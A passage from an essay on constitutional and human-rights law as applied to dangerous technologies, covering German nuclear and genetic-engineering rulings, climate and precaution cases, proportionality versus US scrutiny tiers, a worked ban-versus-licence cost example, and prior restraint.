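According to Winter, experts commonly estimate the probability of the worst accident, a core meltdown with a leak in the containment, at less than about one in a million per reactor per year. For the 32 commercial reactors that Germany built, running for 30 years each, the total probability is roughly one in a thousand. After Chernobyl, officials accepted that the accident was more likely than they had assumed, and they approved a controlled release of radioactivity to keep a containment from exploding. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court ruled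 that terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities were not a residual risk and that operators had to take precautions against them. These reclassifications matter in court because neighbours can sue over a missing precaution but have no standing to demand a further cut in residual risk.

### A duty to look again

The Kalkar judges qualified their approval by adding that the constitution may oblige the legislature to re-examine a law if unforeseen developments cast doubt on its basis. Where reasonable doubts exist, all state bodies must make every effort to recognise dangers in time and counter them by constitutional means.

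This duty is a weak way to force parliament to act. The Federal Constitutional Court left it to "the responsible political organs" to judge whether a danger had become probable, so the body that owes the duty also decides when it applies. The judges said courts should not substitute their own assessment, because no legal criteria existed for it.

Parliament did reconsider the question, setting up a commission of inquiry on nuclear policy in 1979. The Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik"* (1982) gave different majority and minority recommendations on whether to put the Kalkar reactor into service. Builders finished the reactor in 1985. By then the government of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against plutonium and refused the operating licence. The project ended in March 1991 without the reactor ever running, so the farmer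 got the outcome he wanted from politicians after the courts had refused it.

Winter, who has acted as counsel in nuclear cases, reports that no German court ever found a constitutional obligation to give up nuclear power. Courts give the government wide discretion over how to protect people, and give parliament even more. They also weigh the right to health of a plant's neighbours against the operator's property and freedom of enterprise. In later cases the Constitutional Court said it would find a breach of the state's duty to protect people only if the state had done nothing, or if its measures were plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate.

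A claimant also has to make the danger plausible. In 2010 the court rejected a complaint by a woman who wanted the German government to act against experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She feared that its new collider would create tiny black holes and destroy the Earth. The judges held that a claimant must explain how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be, and that general distrust of established physics is not an explanation. This rule prevents anyone from winning a case just by imagining a large enough catastrophe, but it is harder to meet when a technology is so new that science has no settled account of it.

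### Genetic engineering and the freedom of research

The government of the state of Saxony-Anhalt brought the opposite complaint, that the Genetic Engineering Act was too strict. Under the Act, farmers had to report a modified crop to a federal register at least three months before sowing it. Anyone could look up the crop and the plot online, but only people with a justified interest could get the farmer's name and address. Farmers had to take precautions against the spread of their plants. They were also liable to neighbours, even without fault, if stray pollen made the neighbours' harvest unsaleable or meant it had to be labelled as modified. The Act also covered the accidental offspring of organisms used in an approved experiment.

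The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld every provision. It gave the legislature broad discretion because the technology was still controversial among scientists and the public. It also found that the legislature had a particular duty of care, since the long-term consequences were unknown and an organism might be impossible to recall once it had spread. Article 20a of the Basic Law, which requires the state to protect natural resources for future generations, supported the same conclusion.

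*Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens* (Bickenbach, 2011), a critical article, highlights that the court let the legislature assume a "basic risk" in modified organisms. This is the part of the ruling that matters most for other technologies. While the science remained unsettled, the government did not have to prove by experiment that these organisms were dangerous. If the court had insisted on such proof, it would have struck down much of the Act.

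Scientists had the best case against the Act, because the Basic Law protects research without listing any grounds for restricting it. Only another constitutional value can justify a limit. The judges found several, including life, health, the neighbours' property and the environment. They acknowledged that research serves society best when researchers don't have to consider its usefulness, and that field trials are usually a necessary step towards a new product. But the effects of untested organisms are the least understood. The court therefore upheld the same strict liability for university researchers as for commercial growers. If an organism has no market approval, a barely detectable trace of it in a neighbour's crop might be enough to trigger that liability.

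Bickenbach calls these massive intrusions on research. He thinks the judgment tends to treat risky conduct as unwelcome and therefore less worthy of protection. His title refers to the freedom to create knowledge in order to lessen the burden of ignorance. The difficulty is that the state restricted experiments because it knew too little, but experiments are how it would learn more. But the Act left field trials lawful, though more expensive, and the court noted that growers did not have to take precautions so strict that they amounted to a ban. The ruling is good authority for registers, precautions and liability, but much weaker authority for forbidding a line of research.

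In this case, the duty of care served mostly to defend a law that parliament had already passed. The judges went slightly further in one remark, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010). They warned that a legislature that left the accidental offspring of genetically modified organisms unsupervised would risk failing in its responsibility for natural resources. Nobody has yet used that remark to make parliament tighten the Act.

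### The right to life in Strasbourg

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, and the European Court of Human Rights enforces it. Article 2 protects the right to life, and *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) established that this includes a duty to regulate dangerous activities. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the landslide that followed buried slum houses below the tip. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier. A Turkish court later gave two mayors small fines, which it suspended.

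The Strasbourg court held that Turkey had violated Article 2 by failing to prevent the deaths and to properly punish those responsible. States must have rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities, and they must inform the people nearby. The duty applies to private industry as well as public bodies. The case is a limited precedent for catastrophic technologies because Turkey knew of a particular danger at a particular place. The court has generally asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk, and an engineered virus that nobody has yet made would be hard to fit into that test.

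*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) extended protection to climate change, a slower danger. An association of older Swiss women argued that weak climate policy exposed them to deadly heatwaves. By sixteen votes to one, the court found a violation of Article 8, which protects private and family life, and did not decide the Article 2 claim. It held that states have little freedom over whether to fight climate change but considerable freedom to choose how. They must set a date for carbon neutrality and interim targets, calculate a carbon budget or an equivalent, and keep their plans up to date. Switzerland had no such budget and had missed its 2020 emissions target.

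The judges relied heavily on the scientific consensus about climate change. Such a consensus lets a court find that a state has done too little without having to estimate the danger on its own. Specialists in AI or engineered pathogens agree less about how likely a catastrophe is, so a similar case about either would probably succeed only if it asked for a plan, an assessment or a supervisor. Enforcement is also uncertain. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough and did not need to act further on the judgment.

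### Precaution in the constitutional text

France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005, as part of a Charter for the Environment. When damage is scientifically uncertain but could affect the environment seriously and irreversibly, Article 5 requires public authorities to assess the risk and adopt provisional, proportionate measures to prevent it. Because the article protects the environment, it may not cover a danger to human beings alone. It also binds authorities only within their own areas of responsibility. When French mayors cited precaution to keep mobile phone masts out of their towns, the highest administrative court held in 2011 that the decision belonged to national authorities.

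In 2011 parliament banned hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock at high pressure. Schuepbach Energy, an American company that lost two exploration permits, challenged the law. It argued, among other things, that the ban was permanent and Article 5 allows only provisional measures. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, upheld the ban in October 2013. It held that the company could not use the precautionary principle to attack a permanent ban, and reviewed the law under freedom of enterprise and other ordinary rights.

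Article 5 therefore sets a minimum level of protection but does not stop parliament from going further. A parliament that wants a lasting ban can rely on its general power to protect the environment, as France's did, but must then defend the ban against ordinary rights claims.

The precautionary principle also appears in the European Union's treaties, and opponents of deregulation invoke it. GGSC (2026), a German law firm, applies it to EU legislation that treats some gene-edited plants as equivalent to conventional ones. The firm argues that lawmakers cannot assume the risks of these plants are negligible, because nobody has assessed them by scientific standards. Germany's organic food federation, which has an interest in strict rules, published the opinion. The firm would require lawmakers to have proof before they assume safety, whereas the 2010 German ruling allowed a legislature to assume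 a risk without proof.

### Promises to people not yet born

Much of the harm from an irreversible catastrophe would fall on people who do not yet exist. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) reviewed every written national constitution, past and present, for references to future generations. They recorded when the references appeared, analysed the wording around them, and used case studies to see what the clauses had achieved. In 2021, 81 of 196 constitutions (41 per cent) mentioned future generations. The 196 are those of the United Nations members, Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan.

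Their shorter account, *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), describes how clauses on future generations have changed. Before 1990, most appeared in preambles, alongside words such as "liberty" and "prosperity". Later clauses more often impose duties on the state, and "environment" is now among the words that most often appear with them. Today the clauses cover the environment, natural resources, social values and public finance. Dangerous technology is not a separate theme, so someone worried about an engineered pathogen would usually have to rely on a clause about nature.

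Counting constitutional mentions of future generations is a poor measure of protection, since a phrase in a preamble counts as much as an enforceable article. Verfassungsblog reports no case in which a court had enforced a right that belonged to future generations themselves. Courts have instead helped living people who share their interests. In 2021 the German Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left emission cuts after 2030 unspecified, which threatened the complainants' own freedom later in life. It found no breach of the state's duty to protect. Norway's Supreme Court accepted in 2020 that the constitution's environmental article has legal force, but set a very high threshold for enforcing it and let oil licences in the Barents Sea stand. Hungary has an ombudsman for future generations, who can investigate and take part in court cases.

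Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, argues that the cause is political. Future people cannot vote, lobby or challenge a decision, and elected governments answer to voters who want results within a few years. A constitutional clause does not change this unless somebody alive has the right to sue and the text is definite enough for a judge to apply. Many clauses meet neither condition. Alemanno wants all public authorities to consider the long term in their ordinary work. This may well achieve more than another clause, but it depends on the same officials whose short-term focus caused the problem.

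### Courts that stopped a crop

In disputes over genetically modified crops, courts in the Philippines and India have gone further than German courts. The Philippine constitution requires the state to protect the people's right to a balanced and healthful ecology, and the Supreme Court's rules for environmental cases include the precautionary principle. They also provide a special order, the writ of kalikasan (nature), against environmental damage that affects more than one city or province.

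In December 2015 the Supreme Court used this writ to stop field trials of an aubergine carrying a bacterial gene that kills an insect pest. It found scientific uncertainty and a possibility of serious and irreversible harm, and resolved the doubt in favour of protecting the environment. It also struck down the government's rules on modified crops and suspended new applications until officials wrote better rules. Seven months later the court reversed itself, holding that there had been nothing left to decide because the trials had ended and the permits had expired before its first ruling.

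The government wrote new rules and approved two crops for commercial growing, the aubergine and golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits until the agencies could show that the crops were safe and that they had met all legal requirements. The court pointed to conflicting scientific views, which is a low threshold because scientists seldom agree completely about a new crop. The precautionary principle is also little help with golden rice, because a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children, so delay risks serious and irreversible harm too.

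In July 2024 two judges of India's Supreme Court disagreed about whether the government had lawfully approved the environmental release of a genetically modified mustard, DMH-11. The government had approved it in October 2022 on the advice of its expert committee on genetic engineering. Justice Nagarathna held the approval invalid, partly because the committee had not relied on Indian studies of the plant's effects under Indian conditions. Justice Karol found that the committee had followed the rules and considered the relevant material, and he would have let field trials continue under strict safeguards. Both agreed that courts may review such approvals and that the government should draw up a national policy on genetically modified crops. They referred the disagreement to a larger bench.

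### Can judges assess a technology?

One objection to all these cases is that judges are not engineers or biologists, and a judge who hears a few experts over a few days can easily be wrong about a technical question. In Germany, for example, a court in Freiburg held that a planned reactor at Wyhl needed a concrete jacket around its pressure vessel in case the vessel burst. Higher courts overruled it for exaggerating the safety requirements.

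The usual reply is that judges can review how officials reached a decision without deciding the science. They can check whether an agency read the warning it received, published the documents and listened to objectors. In 1979 the German Constitutional Court held that people whose health a reactor might affect have a right to take part in its licensing, because the procedure helps to protect them. Much of what the Strasbourg court required of Switzerland was also procedural. But the Indian judges' disagreement shows that reviewing the process is hard to separate from deciding the science. One judge considered the missing Indian studies a defect in the process, while the other thought the choice of evidence was largely a matter for the experts.

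Court review of procedure can also achieve very little. Winter finds that German courts hardly ever annulled a nuclear licence for a procedural mistake. They investigated the facts themselves, and if they found the licence lawful, they concluded that the mistake had made no difference. One exception was the plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, where judges annulled several permits because of procedural errors and neglected earthquake risks. The plant was already running by then, and its operator threatened to claim compensation. In a settlement with the state government, the operator gave up the plant and the claim, and in return could produce the lost electricity at its other reactors, which then ran for longer.

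## How proportionality and narrow tailoring test a restriction

A company or researcher who challenges a restriction as too strict must first show that it limits a right. The state must then justify the limit. Courts in Germany, Canada and most of Europe use a proportionality test to assess the justification, which German judges developed from nineteenth-century limits on police powers. American courts choose among strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny and rational-basis review.

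### The four steps of proportionality

Suppose a parliament forbids work on dangerous viruses without a licence, and a university sues because this limits its freedom of research. A court that applies proportionality asks four questions in order, and the law must pass each one:

1. Does the law have a legitimate aim? Preventing an outbreak is one. Protecting a state laboratory from competition is not.
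2. Is the law suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim? It need not prevent every outbreak, but a licence that checked only a laboratory's accounts would fail.
3. Is it necessary? The law fails if another measure would work equally well and restrict research less, for instance if inspections alone would prevent as many leaks.
4. Is it worth its cost to rights? At this balancing step, the court weighs the added safety against the lost research. A licence that took ten years to obtain and removed a trivial risk could fail even if nothing else worked as well.

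The necessity step rejects fewer laws than its name suggests, because milder measures usually work slightly less well, and the stricter one then passes. The outcome also depends heavily on how the state describes its aim. Several measures may reduce the risk of an outbreak, but if the state says it wants no risk at all, only a ban can achieve that.

Canada's proportionality test comes from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, and a federal statute presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic meant to sell it unless they proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this presumption violated the right to be presumed innocent. The Canadian Charter allows the government to limit rights if it can demonstrably justify the limits, and Chief Justice Dickson set out a test for that justification. The aim must be "pressing and substantial".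 The measure must be rationally connected to the aim, impair the right as little as possible, and do no harm out of proportion to the aim. The statute failed on rational connection, because possessing a small amount of a drug does not show that someone intends to sell it.

Canadian judges have since been more willing than German ones to reject a strict measure because less restrictive alternatives exist. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), the court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising by five votes to four. The government had not shown that a partial ban would work less well, and it had refused to disclose its own study of the alternatives. In *Hutterian Brethren* (2009), the court added that an alternative need not match the challenged law exactly if it achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner".

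The test in Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a limit on a right to have a basis in law, be necessary, and genuinely meet an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others. The limit must also respect "the essence" of the right, a requirement that *Oakes* does not contain. If a measure destroys that essence, a court can strike it down without weighing its benefits.

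### How American courts choose a test

| Test | Purpose | Milder alternatives | Separate balancing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| German proportionality | Legitimate | The law fails if one is equally effective | Yes |
| Canada's *Oakes* test | Pressing and substantial | The law must impair the right as little as reasonably possible | Yes |
| EU Charter, art. 52 | General interest, or the rights of others | The law must be necessary | Yes, and the essence of the right lies outside it |
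| US strict scrutiny | Compelling | The law must be the least restrictive means | No |
| US intermediate scrutiny | Important, and unrelated to suppressing speech | The law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary | No |
| US rational-basis review | Legitimate | Irrelevant | No |

In the United States, the choice of test often decides the case. Closing a reactor or banning a virus does not usually restrict speech, so a court would apply rational-basis review and accept any conceivable rational reason for the restriction. The government has to do more to justify a law that affects expression. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), a law that targets the content of speech usually gets strict scrutiny, and a law about its time, place or manner gets intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court has been less consistent about laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden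 speech incidentally, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a ban that rested on a prediction about national security. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government did not dispute that a sale within the 270 days allowed was commercially infeasible, so the law amounted to a ban on an app with 170 million American users. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the law's purpose of keeping China from collecting users' personal data was unrelated to what people said on the app. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate which videos people saw.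 That reason comes much closer to regulating content, and the Court avoided it by finding that Congress would have passed the law to protect the data alone.

TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data, since it had better ways to spy. The Court held that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". The government did not have to show that China had ever taken the data, only that its fear was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. A legislature could use this reasoning to restrict a technology before anyone suffers harm. But the government's record in this case described years of Chinese efforts to gather data on Americans, and a government restricting a wholly new technology would have no such history to rely on.

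TikTok also proposed milder measures, including disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with officials. The Court did not ask whether these would work equally well, because intermediate scrutiny lets the government choose a stricter measure if it is not substantially broader than necessary. The Court also noted that the ban was "conditional", since a sale would lift it. The lower court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but would have upheld it under any test, and he worried that arguments over which level of scrutiny applies can obscure the constitutional question. The justices decided the case a week after hearing it, two days before the ban was due to start. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025, which makes the danger look less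 urgent than Congress had claimed.

Five months later, the main issue in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) was which test to apply. Texas required websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because parents could install filters instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and allowed it. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law six to three. Justice Thomas reasoned that states may keep this material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental.

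Thomas also argued that strict scrutiny works only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances", so it cannot be the right test for laws that people have long accepted, such as age checks in shops. By the majority's count, only one law had ever triggered and survived it in a free speech case, a ban on helping foreign terrorist organisations. Justice Kagan, dissenting, called strict scrutiny "highly rigorous but not fatal" and thought Texas's law might well survive it. Her version suits catastrophic risk better, because if strict scrutiny defeats nearly every law, judges who think a safety measure is worth keeping have a reason to move it to an easier test, where the government no longer has to show that milder alternatives would fall short.

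Kent and Denning's theory that judges set the level of scrutiny by how much they distrust officials explains only part of the decision. The majority also emphasized that the danger to children had grown, noting that by 2024, 95 per cent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone and online pornography had become far more extensive and violent.

*Paxton* is a weak precedent for restricting other kinds of information. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Constitutional Law Leading Case* (2025), expects it to have limited impact, because no other content is protected for adults but not for minors. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticises the Court for applying different tests to burdens on speech and bans on speech. A footnote in the opinion limits this distinction to partially protected speech. When speech is fully protected, a lesser burden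 gets the same scrutiny as a ban.

### Germany's ban on nuclear power

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) applied all four steps of the proportionality test to a complete ban on a dangerous technology.

Parliament had decided in 2002 to end nuclear power. It set no closing dates but capped the electricity each reactor could still produce, and owners could transfer unused amounts to newer reactors. In late 2010 a different government raised the caps enough for about twelve more years of operation per reactor. The Fukushima accident happened three months after the extension became law. By August 2011 parliament had cancelled the extension and given every reactor a closing date, the last at the end of 2022 (later moved to April 2023). Subsidiaries of the energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained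 that this violated their right to property.

The judges held that the law restricted how owners could use their property but did not expropriate it, because the state had acquired nothing. The Basic Law always requires compensation for an expropriation. A restriction on use usually needs no compensation, but it must be proportionate.

The court held that ending the residual risk of nuclear power as quickly as possible was a legitimate aim, even if parliament had simply become less willing to accept that risk. It found that closing reactors was a suitable means, although foreign reactors near the border would still endanger Germans. It also found the law necessary, so the outcome depended on balancing.

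The companies argued that parliament had acted irrationally. It had extended the reactors' lives because it thought them safe, then reversed itself within months, although Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The court accepted that there were no new findings but held that permitting a high-risk technology is primarily a political decision, which may depend on whether the public accepts the risk. The worst nuclear accident is extremely unlikely but would be extremely destructive, and science cannot settle how much of such a risk a society should bear. Parliament could therefore respond to an event that had only changed how people saw the danger.

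A serious restriction must still rest on risks that are "realistically recognisable" among the public's fears, so panic about an imaginary danger would not have been enough. Experts had known about the risk of a meltdown long before Fukushima. A wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden change that destroys protected investments.

The cancelled extension covered 1,804 terawatt-hours, nearly twice what remained of the reactors' 2002 electricity allowance. The owners still had a weak claim to it, because they had done nothing to earn it and it had not lasted long enough for them to plan around it. Parliament could take it back without paying for the lost electricity.

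Vattenfall and RWE won on the electricity allocations that parliament had granted in 2002 to make the original phase-out fair. The government had guaranteed undisturbed operation while the reactors used up these allocations, and RWE's share included electricity it received for giving up the Mülheim-Kärlich plant. The new closing dates would leave Vattenfall unable to produce about 46 terawatt-hours, or 30 per cent of its allocation, and RWE between 36 and 42 terawatt-hours. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had more than enough time to produce theirs. Vattenfall's reactor at Krümmel had to close after 27 years, although parliament had meant to allow about 32, and the court found no safety reason for the difference. One reactor could have produced all the electricity the two companies would lose in about eight and a half years, compared with roughly 262 reactor-years for the whole 2002 allocation.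 The judges thought that avoiding this extra operation would improve safety too little to justify breaking the promise to two of the four companies.

The owners also won their claim over money they had spent on their reactors between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. Parliament had encouraged those investments and could not make them worthless without some form of settlement.

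### Paying for a ban

The court left the closing dates in force and told parliament to correct the law by the end of June 2018. Parliament could let some reactors run longer, make it possible to sell the unused electricity on reasonable terms, or pay compensation, though not necessarily at full value. Parliament passed a correction in 2018, but in 2020 the court held that it had never taken effect and would have been inadequate anyway.

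The dispute ended with a contract, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). The state agreed to pay the companies €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could not produce, and the companies agreed to end all their lawsuits, including an international arbitration. *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, a summary by the environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium), puts the state's payments at €2,285 million for lost electricity and €142.5 million for wasted investments. Vattenfall received €1,425 million, RWE €880 million, E.ON €42.5 million, and EnBW, which had not joined the constitutional complaint, €80 million. The environment minister, Svenja Schulze, said the sum was significantly lower than the companies' original demands, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German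 govt decides amended nuclear law settles disputes plant operators*.

Nearly all of this money compensated for broken promises and unequal treatment. The ban itself cost the state much less than it would have if owners had a general right to keep operating. A government unsure about a new technology can therefore limit the cost of a later ban by granting short licences and promising little, although investors will then demand higher returns or stay away.

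In the United States, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a state that deprives land of all economically beneficial use must compensate the owner, unless existing rules of property or nuisance already ruled out that use. Justice Scalia wrote that the owner of a nuclear plant would get nothing if the authorities ordered the plant removed after discovering that it sits on an earthquake fault. Germany closed its reactors without new findings, so an American owner in the German companies' position might have a better claim than Scalia's plant owner, but would still have to show that the land had no other profitable use.

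### Why courts treat bans more harshly

American courts often strike down a law that they classify as a ban on some part of a right without applying any level of scrutiny. The law professor Joseph Blocher argues in *Bans* (2019) that this label hides a difficult judgment, because any restriction can be described as a ban. A driving licence requirement, for example, bans unlicensed driving. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban partly because it covered an entire class of weapons, although the law had exceptions for police officers, dealers and others. Lawyers have since disputed whether military-style rifles are a class of their own or a small part of a larger one.

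Blocher considers three explanations for the harsh treatment:

- On a functional account, "ban" is shorthand for a burden so heavy that people can no longer do what the right exists to protect.
- On a formal account, history or the concept of the right makes some part of it untouchable, however little people need it.
- On a purposive account, a complete prohibition suggests that the government is hostile to the right itself.

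He finds the functional account the most defensible, but only in a limited set of cases, and none of the three removes judges' discretion.

The same problem of classification arises with dangerous technologies. A law against training AI models above a certain size is a total ban on large models but only a partial limit on AI research. A law against altering one virus leaves most of virology unrestricted. On the functional account, a court should look at what researchers can still do and learn, so both laws have a reasonable chance of being upheld. The formal account gives lawyers an incentive to define the forbidden class as narrowly as possible, since almost any restriction is a total ban on something.

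Bans also stop careful users along with reckless ones, which is a practical reason to distrust them. That is a reason to demand more from the government, but it does not justify skipping the analysis. The German judges applied the ordinary steps to a complete prohibition and found that the state had wronged particular owners but did not have to give up the ban.

### A ban and a licence compared

An invented example shows how much depends on the balancing step. Suppose a technology could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A ban would cost $50 billion a year, mostly in lost benefits, and remove all the risk. A licence would cost $5 billion a year and remove 90 per cent of the risk. Let p be the annual probability of the catastrophe without controls.

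The licence is worth having if the expected harm it prevents, 0.9 × p × $10 trillion, exceeds its cost of $5 billion. This is true when p is above about 0.056 per cent, or one chance in 1,800 a year. A ban would remove the last tenth of the risk for another $45 billion, so it is better than the licence only if 0.1 × p × $10 trillion is more than $45 billion, which requires p to be above 4.5 per cent.

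| Yearly probability | Expected harm without controls | Net benefit of licence | Net benefit of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | −$4.1 billion | −$49 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $4 billion | −$40 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $85 billion | $50 billion |
| 4.5% | $450 billion | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | $895 billion | $950 billion |

A risk of 4.5 per cent a year is very high. If it stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 37 per cent.

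The ban passes the necessity step at all of these probabilities, because the licence leaves a tenth of the risk and so is not an equally effective alternative. It passes even at 0.1 per cent, where it costs five times as much as the harm it prevents. At 1 per cent, the ban prevents $10 billion more expected harm than the licence but costs $45 billion more, so a judge should find it disproportionate at the balancing step. A Canadian judge might reject it earlier, by holding that the licence's 90 per cent reduction in risk achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner. Strict scrutiny has no balancing step, so an American judge who thought the ban excessive would have to say that the licence was effective enough, or that the government had defined its interest too broadly.

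The result depends heavily on the assumption that the licence removes 90 per cent of the risk. If it removed only half, the ban would be better at any probability above 0.9 per cent. If it removed 99 per cent, the ban would be better only above 45 per cent. Lawyers challenging a ban would therefore benefit from evidence on how reliably inspectors can enforce a licence. Comparing monetary costs is also incomplete, because a court has to consider the freedom of the people whose work the law forbids, and that freedom has no agreed price.

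### When the imagined harm is vast

The method fails if nothing limits the size of the harm. If the catastrophe would cost a thousand times more, or $10 quadrillion, the ban is better than the licence at a yearly probability of 0.0045 per cent, or about one in 22,000. Someone who values human extinction at more than that can justify a ban at an even lower probability. As with the formula in *Dennis*, an official who wants the ban can justify it by describing a worse catastrophe. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile.

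Courts have mostly responded by requiring some evidence of a risk before they start weighing it. The German judges asked for realistically recognisable risks, and the American justices for reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed because scientists had grounds to fear that it would make human infections harder to treat. The court did not demand proof, but it said that a "purely hypothetical approach" to risk would not be enough. This threshold works well against invented dangers, such as the CERN black holes. It helps less when scientists agree on how a disaster could happen but disagree on whether the odds are one in ten or one in ten thousand.

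For such cases, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a catastrophic harm precautionary principle, which he develops in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under this principle, regulators should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they cannot reliably estimate its probability. In the strongest version, they choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Without any limit, this rule would always favour the ban in the example, since the licence leaves some chance of losing $10 trillion. To avoid that result, Sunstein requires regulators to consider what a precaution costs, prefer the cheapest one that works, and check whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own. The principle is useful against a government that refuses to act without a probability estimate. But these requirements bring back the question of how much to spend, which judges cannot answer with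 much precision without a probability.

A time limit reduces the damage from a wrong guess. Suppose experts think the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent. The average is 5.05 per cent, which narrowly favours the ban. If research later shows that 0.1 per cent is right, each further year of the ban leaves society $44 billion worse off than a licence would. A ban that expires after two or three years makes the government justify any renewal with current evidence. This works only if somebody can do the research in the meantime, so a temporary ban should allow controlled experiments. Legislatures also tend to renew temporary measures, as Switzerland's has done with its moratorium on genetically modified crops.

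Finally, courts could do what Vermeule recommends and count the harm a restriction causes as carefully as the harm it prevents. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. People near the coal plants were not parties to the case in the Constitutional Court, where the nuclear companies defended only their own rights. A court that hears only from the owner and the state can easily miss such harm.

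Weighing a technology's possible benefits against its possible harms also weakens speculative arguments. Anyone can claim that a banned technology might cause the next pandemic or might have produced the cure. Without evidence for either, these claims give a judge no reason to prefer the ban.

Some constitutional limits hold however large the harm. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save others, and did not make this depend on how many people would die. This protection is absolute because it rests on human dignity, but it covers very little of what governments do about dangerous technologies. Courts can still weigh a company's right to run a reactor, or a scientist's right to do a particular experiment, against the potential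 harm.

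## Stopping the publication of dangerous knowledge

Besides banning reactors or viruses, a government may want to stop the publication of a dangerous design or method that anyone could copy once it was public. American courts are more hostile to such an order, called a prior restraint, than to almost any other restriction. They presume that it is invalid, and the government has to overcome that presumption before the text has harmed anyone.

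### From troopships to the Pentagon Papers

English governments licensed printing until 1695. The jurist William Blackstone later defined the liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, which left the state free to punish a writer afterwards. American law now limits punishment too, but it limits orders that block publication more strictly. A prosecutor who acts after publication usually has to convince a jury that a particular text broke the law, whereas a judge or an official can block publication without a jury and must guess what effects the text would have. A court can also usually jail a publisher for defying an injunction even if a higher court later finds the injunction unconstitutional, so publishers tend to obey and then appeal.

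In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. Officials had used the law against Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, which accused the Minneapolis police of protecting gangsters. Chief Justice Hughes allowed for a few exceptions, and his best-known example was the sailing date of a troopship in wartime. An enemy who reads the date can sink the ship that week without further research.

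Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. The newspapers won six to three. The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, and each justice wrote separately. The test lawyers now quote comes from Justice Stewart, whose opinion only Justice White joined. It allows an injunction only if publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would directly cause something like the loss of a ship at sea, though he left open whether the government might suppress information in peacetime if it would set off a nuclear holocaust. White and Justice Marshall stressed that Congress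 had passed no law authorising such injunctions.

### The hydrogen bomb article

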